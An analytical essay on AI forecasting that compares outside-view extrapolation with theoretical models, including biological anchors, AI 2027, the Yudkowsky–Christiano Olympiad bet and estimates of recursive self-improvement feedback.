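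Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* uses sleep to illustrate when past cases are a good guide to new ones. If you have watched many people sleep, you can predict that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but you should be less sure about a cat. One character objects that every project manager will then claim that his project is too different from past projects to be judged by them. The reply is that such managers are fools, which is probably true but doesn't help anyone tell whether AI is too different from past cases.

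Forecasters often call the use of past cases the "outside view" and reasoning about the details of a case the "inside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wants people to drop both terms. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists what he has heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class. He also lists what people call the inside view, and one forecasting model appears on both lists.

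Kokotajlo's complaint about the term "outside view" matters here because the good record of simple forecasts belongs to particular methods. The random walk, for example, beat exchange-rate models in out-of-sample tests. A hunch that AI doom sounds weird has no such record, even if it's called the outside view. A critical review of Kokotajlo's post says that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody proposes giving up those words. That's reasonable, but forecasters can keep the term and still say which method they used.

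### Biological anchors

The model on both lists is one Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding how much to spend on AI risk. It combines a theory of how much computation human-level AI needs with trends in how much developers can afford.

Its steps are simple:

1. Estimate the computation needed to train such an AI. Cotra used several "anchors", such as the computation a human brain does, or everything that animal brains have done over the course of evolution, and weighted them by plausibility.
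2. Project how much computation developers will buy, from trends in spending and in the price of chips.
3. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
4. Find the year in which supply meets the requirement.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports a forecast that gave "transformative AI" a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

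Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which began with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to what a differently designed machine would need. He also expected that if the current approach was going to take until 2050, researchers would find a new one long before then. Defenders replied that the model could still give a rough upper limit on the date. The blogger Nostalgebraist worried that the elaborate model might depend on one or two numbers that Cotra had mostly guessed.

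That worry turned out to be the important one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses a comparison by John Crox to check the inputs to Cotra's model against what happened from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and they became about 200 percent more efficient. Her model predicted that effective computation, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

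Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered the figure because she thought progress on harder problems would be slower. Her reasons were sensible, and she said she had researched this part least, but the unadjusted trend would have been closer to the actual rate.

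Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of 2020, which is roughly the distance the model had to cover, and that growth is constant:

| Growth in effective computation | Yearly growth | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Same, with the unadjusted trend in algorithms | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Actual growth, 2020–2025 | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

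The dates in Cotra's full model were later, but the table shows why her estimate of the brain's computation mattered so little. At her growth rate, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by less than two years, while the error in the growth rate moves it by ten years.

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the effect of AI on AI research and gave 2043, or 2030 with Crox's corrected inputs. Alexander treats 2030 as roughly the right answer, but the AI being forecast did not exist when he wrote, so events had tested only the inputs. He credits Yudkowsky with being right that 2050 was too late, though the new approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared and the old one produced results sooner.

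### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research later that year, and far exceeds human ability soon after. Its supplements contain the forecasting models. One extends METR's time-horizon trend, and others estimate how much each stage of automation speeds up the research leading to the next.

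The most disputed assumption was about the shape of the trend. In one of the model's main cases, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. There is a theoretical argument for something like this, since an AI that could do every task people can do would have no finite horizon, and a plain exponential never gets there. But the assumption almost dictates the answer. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take

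5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about four years, wherever it starts. These are the times needed to reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work:

| Starting horizon | Each doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

Because each doubling in the forecast takes less time than the last, an AI with a time horizon 3,600 times shorter is only 16 months behind. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this criticism in June 2025, adding that the curve fitted METR's older data poorly and that many other curves could fit so few points. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and published a rebuilt model that December.

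In early 2026, they also graded the story against events. On the quantities they could measure, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the programmer the story predicts for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, but 2025 was the easy part to predict. Most of the story's speed comes from AI doing AI research in 2027, which can't be tested yet.

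### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Theorists of AI seldom give different odds on the same event, but Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did so after a long argument in 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous progress, because developers competing for profit would first build a slightly worse version of any transformative system. Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They looked for a question on which their views led to different forecasts, and settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

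In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If we take Christiano's forecast of this as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now give Yudkowsky a two-thirds chance of being the better guide. If the systems had failed, the chance that Christiano was the better guide would have risen only to 52 percent.

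Even that overstates the result as evidence for jumps. Both men thought gold was unlikely. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of it a year earlier, so progress was fast but not sudden, as Christiano's theory would suggest. He had given AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither of the 2025 systems solved it. He may have had the right theory but underestimated how fast progress would be.

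### Does the record of simple forecasts apply?

There are good reasons to apply the lesson of exchange rates and clinical judgement to theories of AI. The theorists have very little data. Many of their arguments also depend on several steps, and five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true. The theorists also rarely find out that they were wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano waited nearly four years for one result. Meehl's clinicians had more feedback and still predicted less accurately than formulas, and Tetlock's experts did worse when they relied on one big theory.

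Some theoretical arguments, though, offer several routes to a conclusion instead of a long chain of steps. Yudkowsky argued against 2050 on the grounds that either the current approach would work sooner or people would find another. Two independent routes with a 40 percent chance each give a 64 percent chance that at least one works, and each further route raises that chance.

A more serious problem is that the record concerns quantities that researchers measured repeatedly, such as monthly exchange rates. It applies well to questions like how AI will score on a set of software tasks next year. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI that can do all of its developers' research would run out of control, because nobody has a series of such cases. The lack of earlier cases also doesn't show that it can't happen, since the first atomic bomb had no precedent either.

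Feedback would also hurt extrapolation more than most structural breaks do. After a single lasting shift, a forecaster who repeats last year's growth rate is soon accurate again. But if AI capability doubles twice in one year, three times in the next, and 4.5 and 6.75 times in the two years after that, the same forecaster's predictions will be too low every year, by a growing margin.

The theories may still be inaccurate. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, reports Davidson's estimate of how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5. A government would want very different plans for the two ends of that range. The theory is more useful for identifying what to measure, in this case the strength of the feedback, than for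 forecasting.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI already helps with AI research, but that alone doesn't produce runaway improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a runaway as depending on a number like the reproduction number of an infection. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and below 1 the effect dies out. In the simplest version of the model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress without changing this number, so fast progress is weak evidence of a runaway.

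Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the loop. Their condition for acceleration that sustains itself, without more staff or chips, is

r × e × c > 1

The three numbers are:

- **r**, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so r is 1.
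- **e**, the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **c**, the number of index points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5.

The condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. The estimate of the actual figure starts from reports by Anthropic engineers that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so productivity rose about 9 percent per point.

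At that strength, a 10 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 5.6 percent, then 3.2, and so on, for a total of about 23 percent. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but each round adds less than the one before.

The result is fragile. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Calculation | Gain per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 9% | 15% |
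| Engineers twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite it but use an older one, partly because their figures for research effort are from the same period as the older estimate. So the verdict depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress, the same quantity Cotra got wrong.

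Someone who expects runaway AI progress can point out that nearly every measurement is rising. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The feedback loop could easily be much stronger today than its average since early 2025. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and called their calibration very loose.

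Sceptics can answer that most of these figures measure activity. Eight times as much code isn't eight times as much progress, and computing spent on AI coders is an input to research, not a result. Self-reports are even less reliable. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Research also needs experiments, and adding AI programmers may only lengthen the wait for chips to run them. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that works on automating jobs, naming data and computing power as the obstacles. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which argues that AI is playing a growing part in its own development, says that fully self-directed improvement has not arrived and isn't inevitable.

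The trend so far favours the sceptics. The Epoch index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, and a self-sustaining acceleration should make that rate climb. But higher spending could also make it climb, and developers have been roughly tripling their staff and chips each year. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how much each company spends on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on AI labour.
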